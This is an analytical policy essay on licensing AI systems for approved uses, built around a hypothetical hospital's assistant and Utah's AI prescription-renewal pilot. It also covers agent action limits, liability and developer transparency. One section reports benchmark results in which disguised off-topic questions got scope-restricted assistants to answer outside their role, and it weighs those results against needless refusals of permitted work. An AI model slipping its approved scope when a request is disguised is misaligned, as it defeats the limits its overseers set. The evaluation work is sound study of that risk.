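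The setting determines what other information is available. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares Doctronic's service with emergency departments, where staff often prescribe without a patient's full record. Emergency staff can at least examine the patient and take vital signs, which a text conversation doesn't allow. If the licence didn't name a setting, Eastmere could move a tool it had tested in a staffed clinic to a phone app.

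"Renewing a prescription" can mean preparing one for a doctor to sign or sending it straight to the pharmacy, so the licence has to list which actions the system may take. The Cicero Institute's bill distinguishes software that informs, advises, acts under supervision or acts alone. A purely informational tool would need no licence, even for life-threatening conditions, but a tool that acts alone would need one even for preventive care. Calling a task routine doesn't show that software can safely do it alone. In a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill.

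A licence that requires human review has to specify who does it, whether they do it before or after the system acts, and what result counts as a pass. Under the October 2025 agreement, doctors check Doctronic's renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy. They check renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then review 5–10% each month. The agreement lists doctors' rate of agreement with the system as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

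In the Doctronic pilot's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, TechTarget reported. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a lab result, so those renewals weren't necessarily dangerous. Legion's standard would have kept a system with that score in the first phase. The agreement Doctronic signed let officials judge whether the system could leave that phase. It also counted all drugs together, so the system could have qualified by renewing cholesterol pills and then started renewing blood thinners. Officials introduced the separate count for each drug group later, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

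Unless the licence requires the operator to keep records, an inspector has only the operator's word for how people used the system. Doctronic has to log every decision point and report monthly on renewals accepted and refused, agreement with doctors, and complaints. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot's progress, records that officials and the company agreed to start with core safety measures and leave most evidence of benefit for later. Eastmere's log should include the snapshot and the approved use for each request, so that it is clear which conditions applied.

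The licence also has to specify which changes the holder may make without a new application, as the FDA's change control plans do. If it is vague about this, cautious holders will apply for approval of trivial changes, such as spelling corrections, while less cautious ones will replace the model without applying.

An expiry date requires the licence holder to return with fresh evidence, so the regulator doesn't have to find a reason to reopen the licence. Utah's agreements, for example, run for 12 months. Patients need protection when a licence ends, and the Cicero bill requires companies in its trial period to have a plan for continuing patients' care.

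Utah can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. That suits a pilot, but a hospital that has reorganised its pharmacy around an assistant needs to know what would end the assistant's use, and a regulator that cites an undefined "safety concern" risks a lawsuit. Saparning lists four grounds for revoking or suspending permission: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds from the regulator. Partial suspension is also useful, as when Utah removed the headache drug butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from Doctronic's list without stopping the pilot.

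The licence must also specify whether uses it does not mention are allowed. Doctronic may not use its legal relief for any service outside its proposal. The Cicero bill instead presumes that an AI service is lawful unless somebody identifies a specific risk.

### How finely to describe a use

Suppose Eastmere proposed this wording:

> The licensee may use the assistant to support clinical and administrative work for the benefit of patients.

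Staff could then use it to diagnose chest pain, decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, or advise a family on ending treatment. A nervous regulator might reply with this:

> The assistant may draft discharge letters of up to 400 words, in English, for adults leaving Ward 6 after a hip replacement, using the March 2026 template.

A letter of 410 words would breach the licence, and so would a letter for a patient moved to Ward 7 overnight because of a bed shortage. Staff would soon learn to ignore the limits, and a regulator sorting through thousands of trivial breaches could miss a serious one.

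A workable rule is to split a permitted use wherever the evidence, the necessary checks or the likely harm changes. A different hospital ward usually changes none of these, but a different drug often does, and Utah found that even a list of drug names was too coarse. Its schedule gives one or two conditions beside each drug, but the operative clause bars only unlisted drugs, so the company could apparently renew a listed drug for an unlisted condition. Officials also described the scope more narrowly than they had written it. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they assured the medical board that the system renewed prescriptions for specific chronic conditions, but the schedule includes cough and cold medicines.

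By May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was proposing more specific conditions. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, Doctronic's system would ask about bleeding and refer any patient who reported it to a doctor. The patient would also need current lab results and a doctor's visit at about day 90. The system couldn't renew short, tapering courses of the steroid prednisone on its own, but it could renew long-term prednisone if the patient saw a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that. The list's single entry for prednisone had covered these two quite different uses. In the same memo, the office describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring, but it asks for a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

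Extra conditions can exclude people. The office considered requiring either a patient's full medical record or a telehealth appointment before renewing a prescription, but worried about the effect on patients without a regular doctor. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults don't have one. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of these steps and record the reason if they refuse.

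### Agents need limits on actions as well as purposes

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Nobody knows its exact tasks until somebody gives it the goal. A ward clerk might ask Eastmere's assistant to get a patient ready to go home by three o'clock. The agent could draft the letter, but it could also cancel a scan, message the patient's daughter or renew a prescription, and each would arguably serve the purpose of discharging the patient.

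The licence has to list the tools the agent may use and the actions it may take with them. For discharge letters, it might allow the agent only to read the patient's record and save a draft. It must still limit the purpose, because a curious employee could use the same permission to read a neighbour's record.

Each purpose needs its own list of actions. If Eastmere pooled the lists, an agent could read a record under one approved use and send a message under another, and the combination could leak private data even though each action was approved. Some tools also allow too many actions to approve as a unit. An agent with a web browser can send email, buy things and fill in forms, so a licence that permits "browser" permits most of what people do online. The licence should also cap quantities, such as renewals per hour, and apply the same limits to any other agent the assistant calls on. Eastmere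 should enforce these rules through the assistant's access rights, because an account that can't cancel scans is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to cancel them.

### Who holds the licence?

Eastmere builds its assistant on a model from Halden, an invented developer that also supplies banks and schools. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether it is time to license clinical AI the way states license clinicians. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, under their proposal the developer would get a licence for the base model and the licensing authority would set its scope of practice. Utah instead makes agreements with the company running the service, and each agreement covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks.

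The deployer is better placed to hold an approved-use licence, because Eastmere can find out whether its doctors read the letters they sign and Halden can't. But Eastmere can't promise that Halden won't change the model, and the regulator can't easily penalise a firm for breaking the terms of someone else's licence. The regulator therefore also needs a signed undertaking from Halden. Halden would keep the approved snapshot available, give notice before changing it, disclose known faults and admit auditors. Eastmere would control access, train staff, carry out the reviews, keep the logs and report harm. If Halden refused to sign, the regulator should reject the application.

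In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a matrix that assigns responsibilities to each party at each stage of a system's life. They tried their wider assessment method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing help. Before granting a licence, a regulator could fill in a similar matrix and check for blank rows, which would mark duties that nobody had accepted.

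A licence would also have to specify who is liable. Under the clinician-style proposal, as summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as systems gain autonomy in lower-risk ones. Private contracts can undo any such arrangement. In its terms of service, Doctronic declared that it couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. Utah officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now reports that its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

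### A draft licence for Eastmere

A licence for Eastmere could read as follows. A "request" is one instruction to the assistant, so a single letter may involve several.

| Field | Terms |
|---|---|
| Holder | Eastmere Hospitals. Its chief medical officer answers to the regulator. Halden has signed a separate undertaking. |
| Snapshot | Eastmere Assistant 3.1, running Halden's model H-7 of 2 November 2026, with the instructions, tools and drug database that Eastmere lodged with the regulator. |
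| Use 1: discharge letters | The assistant may summarise diagnoses, treatment and medicines already in the patient's record. It may not add a diagnosis or recommend treatment. The discharging doctor must read, correct and sign each letter. |
| Use 2: patient leaflets | The assistant may translate leaflets that Eastmere has approved in English into 12 listed languages. A qualified translator must check each translation before staff first hand it out. Consent forms, letters and live conversations are outside this use. |
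| Use 3: prescription renewals | The assistant may renew an existing prescription, unchanged, for up to 90 days, for 40 listed pairs of drug and condition. A warning sign on the list, a missing test result or a patient's request for a human sends the case to a doctor. |
| Review of renewals | A doctor approves every renewal in a drug group before it reaches the pharmacy, until doctors have agreed with more than 98% of at least 250. A doctor then checks the next 1,000 within two working days, and after that a monthly sample set by the regulator. |
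| Users | Clinical staff with Eastmere accounts. Patients with verified identities may also request renewals. |
| Affected people | Patients of any age for uses 1 and 2. For use 3, adults who are not pregnant. |
| Setting | Eastmere's hospitals and clinics, and its patient website for renewals only. Use 3 excludes emergency departments. |
| Actions | Use 1: read the current patient's record and save a draft. Use 2: read approved leaflets and save a translation. Use 3: read the current patient's record and send a renewal to Eastmere's pharmacy. The assistant has no email, web browser or ability to run code. |
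| Records | For every request, including refused ones: time, user, snapshot, approved use, actions taken, output and reviewer's decision. Eastmere keeps these for three years and reports monthly totals for each use. |
| Changes without a new application | Corrections to spelling and layout. Eastmere may add a leaflet language after it passes the agreed test, and must notify the regulator within seven days. |
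| Expiry | 12 months from issue. Eastmere must have a plan for returning renewals to doctors. |
| Suspension | The regulator may suspend one use or all of them after serious harm, false or missing records, an unapproved change, or an off-list use that Eastmere doesn't stop within 24 hours of discovering it. |
| Everything else | Eastmere may not use the assistant for any purpose, or give it any action, that this licence doesn't name. |

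The draft's weakest boundary is in use 1, because a summary that mentions one possible diagnosis and leaves out another can steer the next doctor as effectively as a recommendation. No wording will fully separate summaries from recommendations. The draft also depends heavily on human reviewers. Reviewing even 5% of all requests, the bottom of Utah's long-term range, would mean 100,000 reviews a month, so the regulator has to concentrate checks where mistakes do the most harm.

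### Deciding by score

A regulator still has to decide whether to grant the licence. The most explicit rule for this is the AI Deployment Authorisation Score, which Saparning proposed in 2026 without reporting any trial. Much of the Eastmere draft matches the elements of Saparning's deployment tuple, (M, D, A, H, C, U). The permitted actions (A), human review (H) and intended use (U) differ between letters, leaflets and renewals, so Eastmere has three deployments to score. If the product received a single score, good translation could raise it enough to obscure a dangerous renewal system.

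The approval rule reuses two of the tuple's letters, with R, A, E, C and T standing for the scores on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. The regulator approves the deployment if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. But Saparning also describes τ as a set of separate thresholds, one for each score, and a single minimum can't be compared with five numbers. Suppose a regulator required 90 for control and 70 for everything else, and Eastmere's renewal system scored 80 throughout. Its lowest score clears 70 but not 90. The rule works only if assessors compare each score with its own threshold, in which case the system fails on control.

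Externality, like Risk, needs reverse scoring because Saparning defines it as the size of effects on third parties, such as discrimination and lost jobs. High scores are probably meant to indicate low harm, since Saparning treats a Risk score that drops below its threshold as grounds for suspension.

Assessors could replace R and E with 100 − R and 100 − E, provided they also reverse the confidence intervals. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's interval has to exceed the threshold. If Eastmere's harm score lies between 15 and 35, the reversed score lies between 65 and 85, and the lower end, 65, falls short of the threshold of 70. An assessor who reversed only the lower harm figure would get 85 and approve the system on the most optimistic estimate.

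Even with the arithmetic corrected, nobody has shown what an alignment score of 70 means for a discharge letter, or whether two teams of assessors would arrive at similar scores. Saparning's certificate is more useful than the scores. It would hold the approved scope, conditions, expiry date and revocation status in machine-readable form, so Eastmere's pharmacy system could check that the licence was still valid before accepting a renewal. It would also carry a digital fingerprint of the evidence file, which would reveal only whether somebody had altered the file since lodging it. The fingerprint would not expose fake audits, although Saparning expects it to. If Eastmere lodged a fabricated test report on the first day, the fingerprint would still match when the licence expired.

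## Can a list of permitted uses fit a general-purpose system, and at what cost?

Eastmere's licence names three uses. H-7, the Halden model underlying the assistant, could also explain a payslip or fix a spreadsheet, but staff who asked it to would break the licence, even though they hurt no one. Drugs rarely raise this problem, because a company develops a drug for a condition and tests it on people who have that condition. A general-purpose model has more harmless uses than any regulator could list in advance, and a list of permitted uses forbids every unlisted one until somebody applies.

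General-purpose models are also harder to test. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that pre-market tests work best when they resemble real use, as crash tests resemble common road accidents. Many researchers call general models "taskless" because developers train them on broad patterns in text or images instead of for one job, so a regulator has no particular job to set a standard for.

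### License the deployment, the field or the class

The simplest reply is to license each deployment instead of the model. Eastmere would apply to use H-7 to renew prescriptions, and a bank would apply separately to use it to assess loans. This largely solves the testing problem, because renewing prescriptions is a specific task and doctors can check how well the system does it, but it doesn't help the nurse with the payslip.

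A government could require licences only in high-stakes fields such as medicine, credit and policing. Eastmere could then give staff a second, unlicensed assistant for office work, and nobody would have to list its uses. But staff will sometimes ask the office assistant about a patient, so Eastmere would have to block its access to medical records and forbid staff to use it for clinical decisions.

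A regulator could also approve a class of uses at once, such as "office tasks that involve no patient data and change nothing outside the user's own documents". This defines the class by the data involved and what the system can change, so the regulator doesn't have to list every topic. If a licence should separate uses that differ in evidence, checks or likely harm, it can also group uses that are alike in all three. The regulator still has to believe that it can learn enough about the other office tasks by testing a sample.

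Together these replies make a list of permitted uses workable for a hospital or a bank, but they do little for a public chatbot that takes anyone's questions on any subject, because its operator can't say what the deployment is for.

### When does drug-style approval suit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. A drug company also expects to seek approval for its next product, which gives it a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

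Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make this work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the firms responsible for it. Established tests measure the main risks. Outsiders can see whether a firm has run the required tests and, usually, whether anyone is developing or selling an unapproved drug. The sixth condition is that the industry and the professions around it make the other five easier to meet. Health insurers, for example, help police the market by declining to pay for unrecognised treatments.

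Frontier models, the most capable general ones, fit these conditions badly. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) or attaching new tools to it can change its risks, so it's unclear when it has become a new product. Pharmacologists know to look for liver damage and how to measure it, but nobody has a comparable list of what a general model might do wrong, let alone how likely each failure is. Carpenter and Ezell consider this lack of well-defined risks one of the two greatest obstacles, along with the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions. They say explicitly that they haven't shown that these obstacles can't be overcome, since better evaluations or a different industry structure could change their conclusion.

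A list of permitted uses fits a narrow deployment much better. Eastmere's prescription service has a named operator, a fixed snapshot and familiar errors, such as missing a drug interaction. Thousands of renewals a month would give the regulator enough cases to estimate how often common errors occur. Pharmacies could also refuse renewals from an unlicensed system.

Carpenter and Ezell also suggest requiring approval for deployers' actions, instead of or in addition to developers', because deployers' choices affect the risk. But deployers often lack the expertise and inside information to test thoroughly, which is one reason for making Halden sign an undertaking. The drug system is also imperfect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

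### How far can engineers narrow a general model?

A licence makes off-list use unlawful, and engineers can also make such use harder. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform, meant only to answer questions about the software. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, answering could breach the rules even if the diagnosis is correct, so the assistant has to recognise the request as out of scope and refuse it.

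The cheapest method is to give the model written instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, used instructions to turn each model they tested into 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The instructions set out the assistant's role, what it should answer and what it must refuse. In English, each assistant received 50 questions within its role and 3,351 exam questions that had nothing to do with it. The researchers then repeated the off-topic questions in a disguised form that made them look relevant. These are some of the results for commercial models:

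| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Small percentages matter at Eastmere's scale. Suppose 1% of its 2 million monthly requests were off-list, none of them were disguised, and the rates in the table applied. Claude Opus 4.1 would answer about 970 of the 20,000 off-list requests and refuse about 3,800 permitted ones. GPT-4o mini would answer about 480 off-list requests but refuse roughly 700,000 permitted ones, and staff would stop using it. A licence should therefore set a minimum rate for refusing off-list requests and a maximum rate for refusing permitted ones.

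The developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones. The test is also easier than a real licence in one respect, because a maths question is clearly outside a bank helper's scope, while Eastmere's assistant has to distinguish summarising a diagnosis from suggesting one. "Accepted" means only that the assistant tried to answer, so the first column doesn't measure accuracy.

Results for one model are a poor guide to another. Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the instructions after each question. With Llama-3.3 (70B), refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of in-scope questions. With Gemma-3 (27B), the same reminder cut acceptance of in-scope questions from 74% to 37%. A regulator would have to see results for the exact snapshot and instructions that Eastmere intends to use.

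Fine-tuning restricts a system by changing the model itself rather than its instructions. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model to perform six kinds of language task and refuse everything else, using maths and programming as the examples to refuse. It refused 95% of maths and programming requests, but only 28% of out-of-scope requests of kinds it hadn't seen in training. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activity refused 91% of the unseen kinds, but it also blocked 19% of permitted requests. Fine-tuning worked much better when the training examples were more varied. For images, *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes a method of adjusting a model's internal activity that refused out-of-scope questions more often than fine-tuning did in 41 of 48 settings. This method also has to balance refusing out-of-scope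 questions against needlessly refusing permitted ones.

The weakness with unseen requests matters a great deal for a list of permitted uses, because the last line of Eastmere's licence forbids even the uses that nobody thought of. The regulator should test the assistant with kinds of off-list request that its developers haven't seen.

Engineers could instead build a smaller model that lacks the unwanted abilities. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that this can be hard. They trained small networks to decide whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a string was odd or even. Of 40 networks also trained on four easier tasks, with four positions each, 27 learned the hard task, compared with none of the 40 trained on it alone. A narrow skill can therefore depend on broader training, although Michaud and colleagues call their task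 contrived and note that self-driving cars work without being trained on large amounts of text.

The alternative is to train broadly and then prune, which means deleting the parts of the network that the wanted skill doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often shared parts, so some of an unwanted skill could survive pruning. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a larger example. DeepSeek-R1 sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, and the researchers kept the ones most useful for maths. The pruned model scored 79% on a maths competition, but it also scored 47% on graduate-level science questions and 46% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, so a regulator couldn't treat it as a maths-only system.

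*No More, No Less* (2026) proposes limiting the model separately for each request. A monitor would examine the request, an allocator would decide how much of the model's internal computation it warrants, and an enforcer would make the rest unavailable. In tests, this suppressed chosen abilities with limited damage to others. It would suit Eastmere because leaflets and renewals could have separate limits, but it is still a research method. All these limits can fail, so they can supplement the assistant's restricted access to tools and records but not replace it.

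### Approving a harmful use or delaying a good one

An approval scheme can err by approving a use that turns out to be harmful, or by delaying or refusing a good one. Guha and colleagues describe the same trade-off for updates. Stricter control prevents some harm but stops a hospital from adapting a system to its own patients. A hospital waiting for approval of a repair also has to keep running the faulty version or switch it off.

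Let *p* be the chance that a proposed use is harmful, *H* the loss it would cause before somebody stopped it, and *b* the monthly benefit of a good use. A review takes *t* months and catches a share *d* of harmful uses. The expected losses are

without review: *pH*

with review: *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*bt*

The figures below are invented. The review takes six months and catches 80% of harmful uses.

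| | Prescription renewals | Leaflet translation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the use is harmful | 10% | 2% |
| Loss if a harmful use goes ahead | $20 million | $1 million |
| Monthly benefit of a good use | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| **Expected loss without review** | **$2,000,000** | **$20,000** |
| Harm that the review misses | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Benefit lost through delay | $1,080,000 | $294,000 |
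| **Expected loss with review** | **$1,480,000** | **$298,000** |

Review is worthwhile for renewals, but for leaflets the loss from delay is about 18 times the expected harm that review prevents. Leaflet review would be worthwhile only if it took less than about ten days, which is a good reason to approve translation as a class. Renewal review stops being worthwhile after about nine months. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA's median review time for standard drug applications was 10.1 months in 2018. That was far quicker than the 2.8 years typical of 1986 to 1992, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. If a faster review also catches fewer harmful products, the regulator reduces the loss from delay but allows more harm from approved products.

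The calculation leaves out the regulator's costs and the good uses the regulator wrongly refuses. It also weighs the hospital's savings against patients' injuries as though both fell to the same people. The biggest difficulty is that officials rarely know *p*. For the worst risks from frontier models, they may not know *H* either, and if they assume a large enough *H*, the formula will justify almost any delay. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a horrific imagined outcome shouldn't automatically lead to the most restrictive rule.

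### Would a lighter tool do?

Guha and colleagues compare licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and find practical problems with all four. Disclosure helps when readers can understand, act on and check the information. Checking is often the weak point. In 1994 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of nutrition information on about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

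With a register, officials can connect a report of harm to a specific system and developer. But firms may redesign a product to fall just outside the definition, as Nvidia did when it made a slower chip to avoid American export limits. Guha and colleagues regard auditing as effective but expensive, and it needs agreed criteria and independent auditors. Licensing has the same difficulties as registration, and the regulator must also decide in advance what counts as good enough and have expert staff to approve, monitor and revoke licences. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, estimates that setting up a licensing regime would take months, if not years.

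Registration and a duty to report serious errors would probably be enough for leaflet translation. They wouldn't be enough for renewals, because a register can't stop a dangerous system from reaching its first patient. Guha and colleagues note that governments often require registration or disclosure before granting a licence, so a regulator could begin with a register and add a requirement for approval where reports of harm justify it.

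### Capture, speed, open weights and free speech

Critics suspect that licensing would protect companies that are already large. Stanford HAI warns that it could burden less-resourced developers, impede useful safety research and leave market power with a handful of firms. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis strengthens this worry, because they think approval may work better in an industry with few firms, which would give the regulator a reason to tolerate concentration. One remedy is to lighten the burden for small applicants, as American securities law does by letting smaller companies report less. But a small firm's renewal system can injure patients just as badly as a large firm's, so the relief should apply to fees and paperwork, and every applicant should provide the same safety evidence. Licensing deployments would also leave most research unaffected. It would shift some of the burden to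 small hospitals, but developers could reduce that by preparing one evidence file for many hospitals to use alongside local tests.

Speed is a more practical problem. If Halden replaced H-7 every six months and each review took nine months, Eastmere would never have an approved version of the current model. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough to need a new licence, and nobody has a general answer. Change plans like those the FDA uses cover the updates a company can foresee. For new kinds of system, Guha and colleagues suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision before the full scheme begins. Regulators can also accept early indicators. Many drugs now win approval for shrinking tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. For Eastmere, the indicator might be how often doctors agree with the assistant's renewals, which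 is quick to measure but can mislead if the doctors make the same mistakes as the assistant.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the models. No regulator can recall the copies. A deployment licence still binds a hospital that uses such a model, and compliance may be easier in one way, because the hospital can keep the same file and the developer can't silently change it. The licence has much less effect on an anonymous individual or an operator abroad. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies renting out computing power could detect very large training runs, but this would miss people who modify a model someone else trained. They also consider whether developers would move to lenient countries. In drug regulation, however, Europe's rules gradually became as strict as America's or stricter.

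In the United States, a licensing law would also face a First Amendment challenge as a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until the government permits it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models, distinguish two kinds. Courts presume that a "classic" prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval of model releases as an "administrative" prior restraint, which can survive if the procedure protects applicants. They think the Constitution probably protects algorithms and the text people produce with a model, but probably not the model's weights. The law is unsettled. In 1996 a federal district court sided with a researcher who argued that a licensing rule for encryption software restrained his speech, but the case never reached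 the Supreme Court.

Approved-use licences differ from the release rules that Mark and Scher analyse, and the risk probably depends on the use. States already allow only licensed people to renew prescriptions. A rule requiring a chatbot's operator to get approval before the chatbot could discuss an election would be much harder to defend. Leaflet translation falls somewhere between the two, because its only output is text.

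Mark and Scher think a federal regulator would also need new authority from Congress, and that even then its rule-making might be too slow for AI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, but according to the Hoover Institution, the order expressly rules out its use as authority for mandatory licensing. States have their own licensing powers, which Utah used for its prescription pilot, but the administration has tried to pre-empt state regulation of AI.

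## How much do developers leave undisclosed, and why?

If Eastmere applied for its licence, the regulator would probably begin with whatever Halden had published about H-7. Surveys of real developers suggest the regulator would find patchy evidence about safety testing and even less about where the model is used.

### Missing safety results

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and a second person checked every entry. The researchers did not test the agents themselves. Eight fields per agent concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information on third-party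 testing.

Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities, risks and tests) written for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, so nine of those 13 had no published safety evaluation specific to the agent. A card for the underlying model is not a substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, Halden's tests of H-7 as a chatbot wouldn't show whether Eastmere's assistant opens the right patient's record before renewing a prescription.

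Some of these gaps may reflect tests that developers ran but didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they saw no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something didn't exist. HubSpot, for example, reported that outside specialists had tried to break into its agents, but published neither their methods nor their results. The count may also omit some published tests, because developers had four weeks to correct the entries but commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents.

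*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its risk evaluations. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could clarify or add to their answers, which raised the average by almost ten points. Much of the information that seems to be missing therefore exists inside the company or somewhere outsiders haven't looked.

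Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a final average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the list of companies had changed. Some of the decline was still real, as seven of the nine companies scored in both years scored lower. AI21 Labs had published the size of its training data in 2024 and OpenAI had named its cloud provider, but neither did so in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

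The December 2025 edition is the latest on the Index's website. A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. None of the other six developers scored higher than a D+.

### What a published result can hide

Twelve of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published capability evaluations, but only four published risk evaluations at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a product, while someone may use a risk report to sue the developer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

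Published scores are also hard to check. Two companies released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated an answer from its training data.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale, in about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or how much randomness the model was allowed. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed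 by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. The name of a test can also mislead. A score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" was actually its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family.

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a tool that puts each score in one record with its test settings and a description of the benchmark. In their comparison, another reporting standard, STREAM, covers part of what a report should contain but not the data from individual runs. Better reporting of published tests can't reveal the tests a developer chose not to publish. Evaluation Cards draws on published material and leaves pilot runs and plans made before testing to other systems, such as preregistration.

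Suppose Eastmere reported that doctors agreed with 98% of its assistant's renewals. Eastmere might have tried five versions of the instructions and reported only the best result. The doctors might also have seen the assistant's recommendation before forming their own view, which would make agreement more likely. The regulator could guard against this by having Eastmere file its test plan in advance and report every run.

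### Where the systems are used

Companies disclose even less about deployment than about testing. The Transparency Index's usage indicators cover how much people use a model, for what purposes, and in which countries. Its impact indicators cover the products built on the model and who uses them, including the five largest business users and the five largest government contracts. The last column below gives each average without IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and scored highest on both usage and impact.

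| Topic | Average score, all 13 companies | Average without IBM and Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% | 67% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 36% |
| Risks | 32% | 25% |
| Impact | 29% | 18% |
| Usage data | 25% | 13% |

Six of the 13 companies scored zero on usage data. Even high scores may overstate what outsiders learned, because Wan and colleagues gave credit to companies that admitted they lacked information and named whoever held it. IBM and Writer disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what purposes. The paper includes government contracts and named customers in its impact score, so it gives no separate figure for either.

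All 13 companies published which uses they permit and prohibit. The public can therefore read Halden's rules for using H-7, but cannot see how its customers use the model.

Some companies now publish more about how their AI is used. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 providers and found that the leaders had made significant progress in sharing usage information, while the rest lagged behind. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) drew on anonymised data from its business customers, who numbered more than a million. Aggregate data like this helps officials understand how AI is changing work, but an inspector can't use it to find out which hospitals let a model renew prescriptions.

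For an approved-use licence, missing deployment information is a bigger problem than missing test results. If Halden withheld its evaluations, a regulator with access to H-7 could run its own. But no test of H-7 would reveal that a clinic was using it to renew prescriptions without a licence. Halden might not know either, if the clinic had bought the service through another company, so the regulator would have to collect this information from deployers as well as from Halden.

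### Use inside the developer

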